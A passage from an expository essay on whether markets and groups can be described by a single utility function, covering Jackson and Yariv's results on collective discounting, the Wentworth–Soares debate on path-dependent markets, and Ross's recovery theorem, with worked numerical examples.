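A third reply, by Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin in 1996, concerns whether anyone can test the theory. Kenneth Arrow had concluded that rational behaviour "has in general no implications" for totals. Brown and Matzkin noted that observers see only the prices at which excess demand is zero, not excess demand at a range of prices. But they may be able to see how those prices change when people's endowments change.

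Suppose rice costs 2 coins and fish costs 1, and someone's endowment is worth 4 coins. If the economy contains only one fish, this person can't have bought more than one, so they must have spent at least 3 coins on rice. A year later, rice costs 1 coin and fish costs 2. Their endowment is again worth 4 coins, but now the economy contains only one unit of rice, so they must have spent at least 3 coins on fish. Whatever they bought in one year, they could have afforded in the other with at least half a coin to spare. The observer therefore knows that they violated the weak axiom without seeing any of their purchases.

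Chiappori and Ekeland stress that such tests need data on individual endowments. If only the total endowment is known, the theory again has no testable consequences. Brown and Matzkin therefore restored a way to check whether many separate utility maximisers could have produced a set of prices, but passing that check would not make the market a single maximiser.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv look for the same-family representative described earlier. When people consume separately, its utility from their average consumption must always equal the average of their utilities. They prove that this is possible if and only if the utility functions of the representative and everyone it represents have the form

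V(x, a) = c·x + h(a)

where h(ā) = Σλᵢh(aᵢ), with ā again the representative's parameter and λᵢ the weight on member i. Each unit of a good adds a fixed amount of utility, given by c, which is the same for everyone. The parameter a only adds a constant.

The idea of the proof is simple. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights, and Ana gives Ben an apple. Their average consumption stays the same, so the representative's utility does too. The average of Ana's and Ben's utilities must therefore also stay the same, which means that Ben gains exactly what Ana loses. Since this must be true however many apples each of them already has, an apple must always be worth the same amount to both. Jackson and Yariv make the argument precise with a version of Pexider's equation,

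f₁(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λf₂(x) + (1 − λ)f₃(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy it for all x and y are straight lines with a common slope.

Because h(a) doesn't depend on consumption, it can't affect anyone's choices, so the result requires all the members to rank bundles in the same way. Even identical tastes aren't enough. For example, if two people each have utility equal to the square root of what they consume, and one consumes 0 and the other 4, their average utility is 1, but the utility of their average consumption is √2, or about 1.41. This pair has no representative in Jackson and Yariv's sense. Identical, homothetic tastes are the easiest case for Gorman, though, so the pair does have a demand representative.

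If the members all consume the same thing, the condition loosens to V(x, a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x). This still excludes most of the functions that economists use, including those in the earlier example of a household whose members have coefficients of relative risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8. At consumption x, the household's own coefficient is

Σλᵢaᵢx^(−aᵢ) / Σλᵢx^(−aᵢ)

This is an average of the members' coefficients, but the weights depend on x. With equal λ's, the less risk-averse member's coefficient gets about sixteen times as much weight as the other's when x is 100. At any level of consumption, the less risk-averse member would accept a 50-50 gamble between losing half of it and gaining 60%, while the other would refuse. The household refuses the gamble when its consumption is 1 and accepts when it is 100.

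That isn't incoherent, because the household still maximises the weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Jackson and Yariv note that a group with shared consumption always has a representative if any concave function is allowed. Their theorem rules out a representative from the members' own narrow family, but it doesn't settle whether a function from another family would describe the group, and therefore whether a market has a utility function at all.

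### Groups that disagree about waiting

Differences in patience cause a more serious problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider people who share a stream of consumption but discount the future at different rates. Suppose one person multiplies utility by 0.9 for each year of delay and another multiplies it by 0.5. If the group gives them equal weight, its discount factors are:

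| Delay | Patient member | Impatient member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 years | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

If the group is offered 10 units of utility now or 13.5 next year, it takes the 10, because 13.5 × 0.70 is 9.45. But if the choice is between 10 in year 2 and 13.5 in year 3, the group plans to wait, since 10 × 0.53 is 5.3 and 13.5 × 0.427 is about 5.76. In year 2 it faces the original choice again, and if it still weights its members equally, it abandons the plan and takes the 10.

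The patient member always wants to wait and the impatient one never does, yet the group reverses itself. This happens because the impatient member hardly cares about distant years, so the patient member's preference determines the group's choices about them. Economists call this pattern present bias, and Jackson and Yariv prove that it appears whenever a group maximises a weighted sum of utilities and at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's factor for a delay of t years is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula economists often use to describe present bias in individuals.

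A group might try to avoid reversals by discounting at 0.7 every year, but it would then sometimes overrule both its members. Suppose it is offered a trade in which it gains 47 units now, loses 140 next year and gains 100 in two years. The impatient member values the trade at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, and the patient one at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, so both want it. The group values it at 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 and turns it down.

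Jackson and Yariv construct similar changes for any discount factor that no member has. They conclude that if a group's utility function is suitably smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is consistent over time, it must discount exactly as one of the members does. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is in effect a dictator.

Voting doesn't help either. In another of their examples, three people with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 compare a baseline with two plans:

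| | Plan A: +1 now, −6 next year, +6 the year after | Plan B: +2 now, −6 next year, +3 the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Discount factor ½ | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Discount factor 1 | +1 | −1 |

One majority prefers A to the baseline, another prefers B to A, and a third majority prefers the baseline to B. The group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

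### The laboratory experiment

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people make such decisions for others. Sixty subjects in a UCLA laboratory each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each round, the computer paired subjects at random and paid each of them what their partner's choice gave to a randomly selected member of the group, so subjects' choices affected only other people's pay.

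Nobody actually had to wait. The researchers gave the group members artificial discount factors and reduced their payoffs accordingly. For example, subjects could choose between 105 units in the first period and 160 in the second, for members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 and a third member who got 80 either way. In another round they faced the same choice moved one period later:

| | Payoffs from the earlier option | Total | Payoffs from the later option | Total |
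|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 105, 105, 80 | 290 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| One period later | 21, 95, 80 | 196 | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

More than a third of subjects chose the earlier option in the original choice and the later option in the delayed one. Across all such choices, 75% of subjects were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. The rest showed the opposite bias or a mixture. The published version, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), reports that roughly a third of subjects acted as pure utilitarians, who care only about the total payoff. The others also gave some weight to how equal the payoffs were.

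Subjects mostly saw payoffs with the discounting already worked out, so the experiment shows more about how people weigh one person's gain against another's than about how they think about time. The arithmetic alone makes anyone who always picks the larger total look present-biased in the table above. The experiment adds evidence that people asked to choose for a group use something close to that total.

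### Whether the inconsistency is unavoidable

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a group can respect all its members' preferences without breaking its plans. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes an extra requirement, which Millner and Heal call time invariance: the group must rank future streams the same way whenever it considers them. Consistency and time invariance are equivalent for a person with a constant discount factor, but not for a group.

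If the group drops time invariance, it can keep its plans by changing its members' weights over time. Each member's weight at year τ must be proportional to their original weight times the τ-th power of their discount factor. In the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the equal weights become about 0.76 and 0.24 by year 2. The group then values 13.5 received a year later at about 10.9, so it waits, as it had planned.

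A group like this has a single utility function, which ranks complete streams of consumption from the starting date onwards. But someone who met the group in year 2, without knowing when it started, would see different preferences from someone who met it in year 0. Millner and Heal think this dependence on the starting date is often reasonable for a fixed set of people, especially if what matters is how well each person's whole life goes. They find time invariance more plausible when successive generations make the decisions.

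People in a market don't have to share one stream of consumption, because each can save or borrow separately. Koulovatianos (2005), in *Preferences and the Dynamic Representative Consumer*, asks when their total consumption matches that of one consumer for every distribution of wealth. If people are equally impatient, several families of utility functions work. If they differ in impatience, only exponential utility does:

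uᵢ(c) = −e^(−c/βᵢ)

With this function, a person's consumption grows by βᵢ(r − ρᵢ) coins a year, where r is the interest rate and ρᵢ is the rate at which they discount the future. This growth doesn't depend on wealth, so moving wealth between people doesn't change how total consumption grows. The representative consumer also has exponential utility. Jackson and Yariv's theorem excludes exponential functions because it requires utilities to match at every conceivable allocation, whereas Koulovatianos only requires total demand to match at the allocations people choose.

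This result depends on an implausible picture of saving. If the interest rate rose, a rich person and a poor person with the same βᵢ and ρᵢ would change their consumption growth by the same absolute amount. The result also applies only while everyone's consumption stays within the range where the formula holds, which is hard to maintain for long. Koulovatianos cites a 1980 result by Becker that when people have different constant rates of impatience, the most patient eventually own everything.

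## The distribution of wealth as a market's internal state

In most markets, total demand depends on how wealth is divided, and trading changes that division. Wentworth's argument against a market utility function depends on both facts. *Why Subagents?* treats the distribution of wealth as an internal state, a variable that affects the market's choices but doesn't appear in its prices or total holdings. Two markets with the same prices and total holdings could then respond differently to the same offer because different traders hold the wealth.

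In the post, a market accepts an outsider's offer if the traders have at least one way to divide it among themselves, possibly while also trading with one another, that leaves no trader worse off.

### One price, two answers

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives an example with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own different amounts of peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility from owning p peppers and m mushrooms is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m, and Bob's is log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m. A number's logarithm to base 100 is half its logarithm to base 10, so Alice cares twice as much about a 1% change in her peppers as about a 1% change in her mushrooms, and the reverse is true for Bob. The market price of a mushroom is 3 peppers.

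The published version appears to swap the two traders' holdings. At this price, a trader stops trading when 3 more peppers would add as much utility as one more mushroom. For Alice, this means 3/p = 1/(2m), so she holds 6 peppers per mushroom. For Bob, it means 3/(2p) = 1/m, so he holds 1.5. The dialogue gives Alice 1.5 and Bob 6, apparently because it doubles a term that it should halve. With those holdings, a mushroom would be worth 0.75 peppers to Alice and 12 to Bob, so the market price would depend on which trader owned almost everything. With the correct holdings, both traders would refuse the dialogue's offer of 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, because it is below the market price.

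A higher offer rescues the example. Suppose an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms:

| | Alice owns nearly everything | Bob owns nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the trade | 120,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 30,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms |
| Holdings after the trade | 180,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 90,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms |
| Change in the owner's utility | +0.026 | −0.062 |
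| Response | Accept | Refuse |

Either owner would sell a single mushroom for slightly more than 3 peppers. But for 10,000 mushrooms, Alice would want at least about 49,700 peppers, and Bob would want 90,000. The price can be used to predict how a market will respond to small offers, but not to large ones.

This doesn't yet rule out a utility function over total quantities. Bob's market has a quarter as many peppers as Alice's, and one person could value a mushroom at 3 peppers in both situations but respond differently to a large offer. Ruling it out requires two markets with the same totals. If Bob owned 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, as Alice does, the price in his market would be 12, and he would still refuse the offer that Alice accepts. A function of the totals would then have to rank 180,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms both above and below 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms,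 which is impossible.

One could still object that these are two different markets, which nobody expects to have the same utility function. A more convincing example would start with one market and show that its later choices depend on how it got to a given point. Soares notes that his example relies on different starting distributions of wealth. He had heard that other examples don't need them, at least if the utility functions aren't logarithmic, and he asked for a simple one.

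In his interview on the podcast AXRP, Wentworth described such a case in outline. The traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares. After some trading with outsiders, they hold 150 of each. Depending on which trades they made along the way, they will now swap the two stocks either one for one or two for one. Filan asked for the numbers, but Wentworth couldn't give them on the spot because the calculation is "messy as all hell".

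### Two paths from one starting point

The calculation is manageable for two traders with logarithmic utility. Trader A always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and one third in Google, and trader B does the reverse. At first a Google share costs one Apple share, and each trader's wealth is worth 100 Apple shares. An outsider then quotes a price for Google in Apple shares, and buys or sells as much as A and B want at that price. Later the outsider quotes a new price, and they trade again.

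If the first quote is 4, A's 66.7 Apple and 33.3 Google shares are worth 200 Apple shares. She wants two thirds of that in Apple, so she sells half her Google shares and ends up with 133.3 Apple and 16.7 Google. The other steps work in the same way:

| | Price of Google | A's Apple and Google | B's Apple and Google | Total Apple and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 33.3 and 66.7 | 100 and 100 |
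| First path, step 1 | 4 | 133.3 and 16.7 | 100 and 50 | 233.3 and 66.7 |
| First path, step 2 | 1 | 100 and 50 | 50 and 100 | 150 and 150 |
| Second path, step 1 | 4.860 | 152.4 and 15.7 | 119.1 and 49.0 | 271.6 and 64.7 |
| Second path, step 2 | 2.571 | 128.5 and 25.0 | 81.7 and 63.6 | 210.2 and 88.6 |
| Second path, step 3 | 0.980 | 102.0 and 52.0 | 48.0 and 98.0 | 150 and 150 |

Both paths end with 150 shares of each company, but a Google share is worth 1.00 Apple shares after the first path and 0.98 after the second. If someone then offers to trade a small amount of Google at 0.99, the traders will buy after the first path and sell after the second. A single utility function over total holdings can't produce both responses. The traders started with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility functions, so the example requires neither of the conditions Soares mentions, only that A and B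 have different tastes.

The difference comes from how each path divides the gains from trade. A and B both gain whenever the quote jumps, because they can refuse to trade. When Google goes from 1 to 4, A gains as much as if all her holdings had grown by 26%, and B as much as if his had grown by 19%. When the price falls back to 1, A gains 19% and B gains 26%, so both end up 50% better off. The second path has one large rise, which favors A, and then two smaller falls, which favor B but produce less gain than a single large one. A ends up 54% better off and B only 46%. A now has about 51.5% of the wealth, and since she prefers Apple, Google is worth slightly less. The traders' gains come from the outsider, who loses 50 shares of each company on either path.

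If the outsider had moved the quote in tiny steps, hardly anyone would have gained, and returning the quote to 1 would have restored the original holdings. The market's internal state changes here because the outsider offers its members better terms than they require to trade.

A 2% difference in price is much smaller than the one Wentworth described. When total holdings of the two companies are equal, a Google share would be worth 2 Apple shares if B owned everything and half an Apple share if A did. But neither trader ever accepts a loss, so both must end up at least as well off as they started. At 150 shares of each company, the price of a Google share must therefore be between about 0.78 and 1.28 Apple shares, whatever prices the outsider quotes along the way. Wentworth's contrast between one-for-one and two-for-one would need traders with more sharply opposed tastes.

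### Path dependence without an outsider

A market can also change its internal state if people trade before the price has settled. In textbook theory, an imaginary auctioneer named after Léon Walras finds the equilibrium price first and only then lets people trade. In a non-tâtonnement process, people instead trade at a series of other prices along the way. *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (2025) models a random version. Its auctioneer, named after Edgeworth, calls out successive prices at which some trade would benefit people, and trade remains possible until the allocation is Pareto efficient.

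Ana and Ben, the shoppers from earlier, show why the early prices matter. Each starts with 4 apples and 4 loaves. If they wait to trade at the equilibrium price, an apple costs one loaf. But if Ben first sells Ana one apple for 1.5 loaves, which makes both of them better off, Ana has 5 apples and 2.5 loaves, and Ben has 3 apples and 5.5 loaves. At the new equilibrium price, an apple costs only about 0.93 loaves. There are still 8 apples and 8 loaves in total, but Ana overpaid for her first apple, so she has less to spend on others.

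### When the division of wealth makes no difference

The gap between the two paths disappears if A and B have the same tastes. If both always kept half their wealth in each company, a Google share would be worth one Apple share whenever the total numbers of shares were equal, regardless of who held them. *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of households that share the same homothetic preferences over risk and time. Every household in a group holds the same portfolio as a share of its wealth, so it makes no difference whether wealth in the group is perfectly equal or has a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.5. According to the paper, the result would fail if tastes were not homothetic or households in the group differed in risk aversion. Identical homothetic tastes are a special case of Gorman's condition.

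Fixed incomes would help too, as in Eisenberg's result and the similar one in *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958). But A's and B's incomes aren't fixed, because their wealth consists of the shares whose prices are changing. This is normal in a stock market.

### How a market's risk aversion drifts

People differ a lot in how much risk they will accept. *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules* (Hara, Huang and Kuzmics, 2007) cites survey estimates by Barsky that put the median coefficient of relative risk aversion at around 7, with about 5% of people at 1.3 or less and another 5% at 33 or more. A market's risk aversion therefore depends on how wealth is distributed among these people.

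The paper uses a formula derived from work by Robert Wilson. It assumes that people agree on the probabilities and share risk efficiently. Relative risk tolerance is one divided by relative risk aversion, and the market's risk tolerance is the average of its members', weighted by their shares of total consumption:

1/R = s₁/R₁ + s₂/R₂ + …

Here R is the market's relative risk aversion, Rᵢ is person i's, and sᵢ is person i's share of consumption. Suppose a bold investor has a relative risk aversion of 2 and a cautious one has 10. If they consume equal amounts, the market's risk tolerance (1/R) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, so its risk aversion is about 3.3. If the bold investor's share falls to 30%, the market's tolerance falls to 0.22 and its risk aversion rises to about 4.5. An economist who estimated the market's risk aversion before and after the shift might conclude that the investors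 had become more cautious, when only their shares of consumption had changed.

Booms and recessions cause some of this drift. Bold investors take on more risk, so they gain more in good times and lose more in bad times. Veronesi (2019) finds in *Heterogeneous Households under Uncertainty* that the wealth share of risk-tolerant households rises as the economy expands and the stock market goes up. Garleanu and Panageas study the market price of risk, which is the extra return on the stock market divided by its volatility. In the version of their model where people have constant relative risk aversion, this price is an average of its value if everyone were bold and its value if everyone were cautious. The average depends only on the two groups' risk aversion and consumption shares, and it rises in recessions.

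But this kind of drift is compatible with a single utility function. If people insure one another efficiently, their Pareto weights stay fixed, and total consumption alone determines everyone's share. The market then behaves like one person who is less cautious when rich than when poor. The effect is fairly weak in the example. If the two investors start with equal shares and total consumption falls by 10%, the market's risk aversion rises only from about 3.3 to 3.5. Total consumption would have to fall by about 42% to raise it to 4.5.

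A transfer of wealth, by contrast, changes the Pareto weights, as Ben's gift to Ana did. The market's risk aversion can therefore change while total consumption stays the same, and no utility function over total consumption can describe the market both before and after the transfer. Taxes, inheritance and uninsured bad luck can all move wealth this way.

There is some evidence that such transfers affect prices in actual markets. *The Equity Premium and the One Percent* (Toda and Walsh, 2020) starts with a model in which investors differ in risk aversion or beliefs. In the model, moving wealth from someone who holds fewer stocks to someone who holds more lowers the equity premium, the extra return that stocks offer over safe assets. Rich people hold more stocks, so the model predicts lower returns after inequality rises. In US data, when the top 1%'s share of income rises, the stock market's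 excess return over the following year falls significantly, even after controlling for the usual predictors of returns. This is a correlation, and income shares are only a rough guide to wealth shares. The finding also fits a market in which the rich are more optimistic about stocks but no more tolerant of risk.

In some models the drift eventually stops. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) proves that only one type of consumer survives in the long run, meaning that its consumption becomes almost all of the total. The survivor is the least risk-averse type if people differ only in risk aversion and the economy grows fast enough relative to its volatility, but the most risk-averse type if people have strong enough habits. In both cases, the survivor's utility function would eventually describe the whole market. A real market may never reach that point,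 since new investors keep arriving with their own tastes and money.

### Making ownership part of the outcome

Soares replies that Wentworth has chosen the wrong set of outcomes, though he doesn't deny that wealth matters in these examples. People who care about their own peppers might, as a group, have preferences over how the peppers are allocated, but nobody should expect the group to have preferences over the total number. A market can reasonably treat 60,000 peppers for Alice differently from 60,000 for Bob. In Soares's view, the internal state appears only because Wentworth looks at the totals.

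Economists had made a similar point decades earlier. A community indifference curve joins combinations of total goods that are supposed to be equally good for a society. *Social Indifference Curves* (Samuelson, 1956) proved that such curves don't exist in general. The economist Pierre Lemieux explains that two totals can be equally good for a society only given some distribution of the goods, because social utility must depend partly on who gets what. In the share-trading example, one can draw a curve through all the totals that are just enough to keep A and B as well off as they are at the end of the first path, and another curve for the second path. These two curves cross at 150 shares of each company, but a single person's curves of equal utility can never cross.

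Soares's reply removes the contradiction. The first path leaves A with 100 Apple shares and 50 Google shares, and the second leaves her with 102 and 52. If these are different outcomes, it isn't odd that the prices differ. The market's response then depends only on its current allocation, and the path matters only because it determines that allocation.

Wentworth uses the same technique in *Why Subagents?*, where he imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two separate states removes the path dependence. This works for any system whose choices depend on its history, so success with a particular system is no evidence that the system has a utility function. Soares's version is less arbitrary, because traders care about what they own and a market's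 records could show who owns what.

But it doesn't supply a complete ranking. A is better off at the end of the second path, and B at the end of the first. No trade that both would accept leads from one allocation to the other, so the market stays at whichever it has reached. Wentworth makes this point more generally, saying that traders never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves. The two allocations aren't equally good either because, as with the anchovy pizza, a slightly better version of one would still be unranked against the other.

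Negishi's weighted sum of utilities doesn't give a single ranking of the two final allocations, because its weights depend on the path. The sum is higher at the end of the first path with equal weights, which match the traders' wealth after that path, and higher at the end of the second with weights of 0.515 and 0.485, which match their wealth after the second. Each path leads to the allocation that is best by its own weights, so the market's behavior gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other. In the dialogue, Wentworth objects that a market with unranked allocations will pass up certain gains, and Soares replies that clever enough traders would make side deals to capture them.

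Redefining outcomes also has a practical cost. Wentworth told AXRP that he wanted to model a market as an expected utility maximiser because it would then be much simpler to reason about. Describing the total holdings of two stocks takes two numbers, but describing who holds them in a market of a thousand traders takes two thousand. Sometimes a summary is enough. In the share-trading example, the price of Google depends only on the two totals and on A's share of the wealth, s:

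price of Google = (total Apple ÷ total Google) × (2 − s)/(1 + s)

An outsider who knew both traders' tastes could use this formula to work out s from the price and the totals. With many kinds of traders, though, many distributions of wealth would fit the same price. And if traders have habits, even a complete list of current holdings may not be enough to predict what they will do, because their tastes also depend on past consumption.

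## Reading a market's beliefs and tastes from its prices

Even if the distribution of wealth never changed, an observer would struggle to learn a market's beliefs from asset prices, because prices also reflect its tastes. Economists would like to separate the two, partly to make forecasts. For example, *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices and Predicting the Equity Premium* (2026) uses option prices to predict the extra return on stocks.

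### The pricing equation

An investor consumes c₀ today and will consume cⱼ next year if state j occurs. She gives state j a probability of πⱼ and multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor δ. The state price qⱼ is what she pays today for a claim that pays one coin if state j occurs and nothing otherwise.

If she buys slightly more of this claim, each coin costs her qⱼU′(c₀) in utility today, where U′ is marginal utility, and adds δπⱼU′(cⱼ) to her expected utility. If the gain were larger than the cost, she would buy more, and if it were smaller, she would sell some. At her best choice the two are equal, so

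qⱼ = δ × πⱼ × U′(cⱼ)/U′(c₀)

Economists call qⱼ/πⱼ, the price per unit of probability, the pricing kernel or stochastic discount factor. It is high in states where people are poor and need money more. The equation holds for any investor who can trade the claims freely. Ross (2015) explains in *The Recovery Theorem* that it also holds for a representative agent whose consumption equals the economy's total, if markets are complete and utility adds up over time.

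Suppose total consumption is 100 today and will be 110 in a boom or 90 in a slump. The state prices are 0.45 for a boom and 0.55 for a slump. At least three different representatives fit these prices:

| Representative's utility | Chance of a boom | Discount factor | Expected return on a claim to next year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 45% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Logarithmic (relative risk aversion of 1) | 50% | 0.99 | 1% |
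| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 55% | 0.99 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so each state's probability is proportional to its price times its consumption. Since 0.45 × 110 and 0.55 × 90 are both 49.5, the two states are equally likely. With a relative risk aversion of 2, marginal utility is 1/c², so each price is multiplied by consumption squared. This gives 5,445 for a boom and 4,455 for a slump, so the chance of a boom is 55%. With a risk aversion of 7, the survey median mentioned earlier, it would be 77%.

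The last two representatives have the same discount factor, so knowing how patient people are wouldn't tell an observer which one is right. The three rows could describe three real traders in one market, each content to consume 110 in a boom and 90 in a slump. They would disagree about how likely a boom is even though they agreed on every price.

In practice, observers estimate state prices from options. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, the strike. Suppose a share index always ends the month on a whole number. If someone buys one call with a strike of 99, sells two with a strike of 100 and buys one with a strike of 101, they receive one coin if the index ends at exactly 100 and nothing otherwise. The cost of this bundle is therefore the state price for the index ending at 100. Breeden and Litzenberger worked out the general version in 1978.

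To get further, economists need something besides prices. Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, explain that researchers typically take two of the three quantities (state prices, probabilities and the kernel) and calculate the third. Some estimate the probabilities from past returns, which assumes that investors' beliefs match history. Others assume a utility function and calculate the probabilities, which takes for granted the tastes that Wentworth asks about.

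### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross claimed that under certain conditions an observer can recover both the probabilities and the kernel from state prices alone. The observer needs to know the prices in the economy's current state and those that would hold in every other state.

The theorem assumes that the economy has a finite number of states and can eventually get from any state to any other. Nobody can make a riskless profit at no cost, and prices depend on the current state but not on the date. The most important assumption, which Ross calls transition independence, is that the kernel for a move from state i to state j has the form

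kernelᵢⱼ = δ × hⱼ/hᵢ

where h is some positive number attached to each state. If there is a representative agent with ordinary utility, h is marginal utility. The kernel then depends only on where the economy starts and ends, and not on the path between them.

Suppose consumption moves between 110 and 90, and the representative has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.99. A boom has a 90% chance of lasting another year, and a slump has an 80% chance. By the pricing equation, the state prices are:

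| | Price of a coin in a boom next year | Price of a coin in a slump next year |
|---|---|---|
| If the economy is in a boom now | 0.891 | 0.121 |
| If the economy is in a slump now | 0.162 | 0.792 |

An observer who sees only this table can work backwards. Let pᵢⱼ be the price in row i and column j, and fᵢⱼ the unknown probability of moving from i to j. Transition independence implies that

fᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼhᵢ/(δhⱼ)

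The probabilities in each row must add up to 1. If z is defined as 1/h, this means that for each state i,

pᵢ₁z₁ + pᵢ₂z₂ = δzᵢ

In matrix form this is Pz = δz, so z is an eigenvector of the price matrix, a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. According to the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a matrix like this has only one eigenvector whose entries are all positive, apart from the choice of units. Here it is (110, 90). The first row gives 0.891 × 110 + 0.121 × 90 = 108.9, which is 0.99 × 110, and the second gives 89.1, which is 0.99 × 90. The observer now has the discount factor and the ratio of marginal utilities, and can use the formula for fᵢⱼ to recover the probabilities of 90% and 80%.

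The observer can discard the matrix's other eigenvector, (11, −18), because it would mean that an extra coin makes people worse off in one state.

The assumption that the kernel is transition independent matters because it reduces the number of unknowns to the number of prices. With m states there are m² prices. Under this assumption, the unknowns are m(m − 1) probabilities, m − 1 ratios of marginal utility and one discount factor, for a total of m². Without it, the kernel alone could have m² unknown values.

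The theorem also requires a complete enough description of the states. In the share-trading example from the previous section, an analyst who defined states by total holdings would find different prices on different visits to the same state. The state would have to include the distribution of wealth, or something that tracks it.

### Getting the missing rows

Options traded today give state prices only for the economy's current state. Ross infers the other rows from options with later expiry dates. If the economy is in a boom now, a coin that arrives only if there is a boom in two years costs

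0.891 × 0.891 + 0.121 × 0.162 = 0.8135

The first product covers the path through another boom, and the second covers the path through a slump. Someone who knows the one-year prices and this two-year price can solve for the 0.162 in the slump row.

This step is very sensitive to errors. If the observer overestimates the two-year price by 0.5%, the 0.162 becomes 0.196. With the other prices unchanged, the recovered relative risk aversion falls from 1 to about 0.4, and the discount factor rises slightly above 1, as if people preferred to wait.

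Ross had similar trouble when he applied his theorem to option prices from 27 April 2011 on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Using eleven index levels as states and quarterly time steps, he recovered a discount factor of 1.0018, but monthly data gave 0.9977. His state prices also implied a three-year interest rate of 7.93%, far above actual rates then.

The recovered expected return on the index was about 6% a year, compared with 10% in the historical data. Ross was most interested in crashes. The recovered probability that the index would fall by more than 32% in six months was 1.2%, compared with 0.08% in his simulations based on returns between 1960 and 2010. If the recovered figure is right, investors thought a crash was much more likely than past returns would imply, and were not merely paying a high premium for protection against one. Ross described the exercise as illustrative,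 and one day's prices can't show whether the method works.

### The permanent component

The main theoretical objection concerns growth. Suppose consumption rises or falls by 10% each year from its current level, instead of moving between two fixed levels, and the chance of a rise is 55%. The representative has a relative risk aversion of 2 and a discount factor of 0.99. State prices are then always 0.45 for a rise and 0.55 for a fall, the same as in the first example.

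An analyst who treats "rise" and "fall" as the two states gets a matrix with two identical rows, each adding to 1. Its positive eigenvector is (1, 1). The analyst wrongly concludes both that the representative is risk-neutral and that the representative believes a rise has a 45% chance. Ross proved that with finitely many states, his method always gives risk neutrality if the riskless interest rate is the same in every state.

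Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016), in *Misspecified Recovery*, explain what goes wrong in such cases. They show that any kernel in a finite-state economy like Ross's can be written as

kernelᵢⱼ = δ × (zᵢ/zⱼ) × gᵢⱼ

where δ and z come from the price matrix, as in Ross's method. From any starting state, the average of gᵢⱼ, weighted by the true probabilities, is 1. When one multiplies the kernels for many successive years, the z's cancel except for the first and the last. The g's don't cancel, so a shock to them has a lasting effect on how people value money. Economists call this part the permanent component, or the martingale component.

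Ross in effect assumes that every g is 1. If that is wrong, the method recovers gᵢⱼ times the true probability. In the growth example, g is about 0.82 for a rise and 1.22 for a fall, so the method puts the probability of a rise at 0.82 × 55%, or about 45%, when the true probability is 55%. The recovered probabilities are too pessimistic because they also reflect investors' dislike of permanent losses.

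Treating every level of consumption as a separate state doesn't fix this, because there are then infinitely many states and the price equation has many positive solutions. If c is the level of consumption, z = 1, z = c and z = c² all work, with discount factors of 1, 0.99 and 0.99. These are the three representatives in the first table, so the analyst still can't tell which one is right. Ross found the same problem in a model of steadily growing consumption. *A representative agent model based on risk-neutral prices* (2018) likewise narrows the possible probabilities, in continuous time, to a family with one free parameter but doesn't determine which member is correct.

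Recovery can sometimes work even with infinitely many states. *Ross Recovery with Recurrent and Transient Processes* (2014) cites a proof by Qin and Linetsky that it can work in continuous time if the state is recurrent, which roughly means that the state keeps returning to where it has been. One could meet this condition by assuming that consumption always returns to a trend eventually. Borovička and colleagues argue that if consumption returns very slowly, many wrong solutions will fit the prices almost as well as the right one.

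The two sides also disagree about recursive preferences, under which people care how today's news changes their prospects for all later consumption. Ross says in a footnote that a standard version of these preferences satisfies his assumption. Borovička and colleagues calculate the kernel for one case and find that it generally has a permanent component, even if consumption always returns to trend.

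Economists can test whether the permanent component is large. Without one, the kernel would be the inverse of the return on a bond that matures in the very distant future, and no portfolio could have a higher expected logarithmic return than that bond. US stocks have outperformed bonds over long periods, which is hard to reconcile with this implication. Borovička and colleagues cite two studies, by Alvarez and Jermann and by Bakshi and Chabi-Yo, that use returns on long-term bonds and other assets and find a substantial permanent component. Despite this evidence, Ross's assumption could still hold for investors' own beliefs if those beliefs differ systematically from what actually happens.

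Borovička and colleagues also show how large the distortion could be, using Bansal and Yaron's well-known model of consumption. Applying Ross's method in that model would yield lower growth and higher volatility than the true values. The recovered probabilities would be close to the risk-neutral ones, which come from rescaling state prices to add up to 1. Almost all the premium investors demand for bearing consumption risk would disappear.

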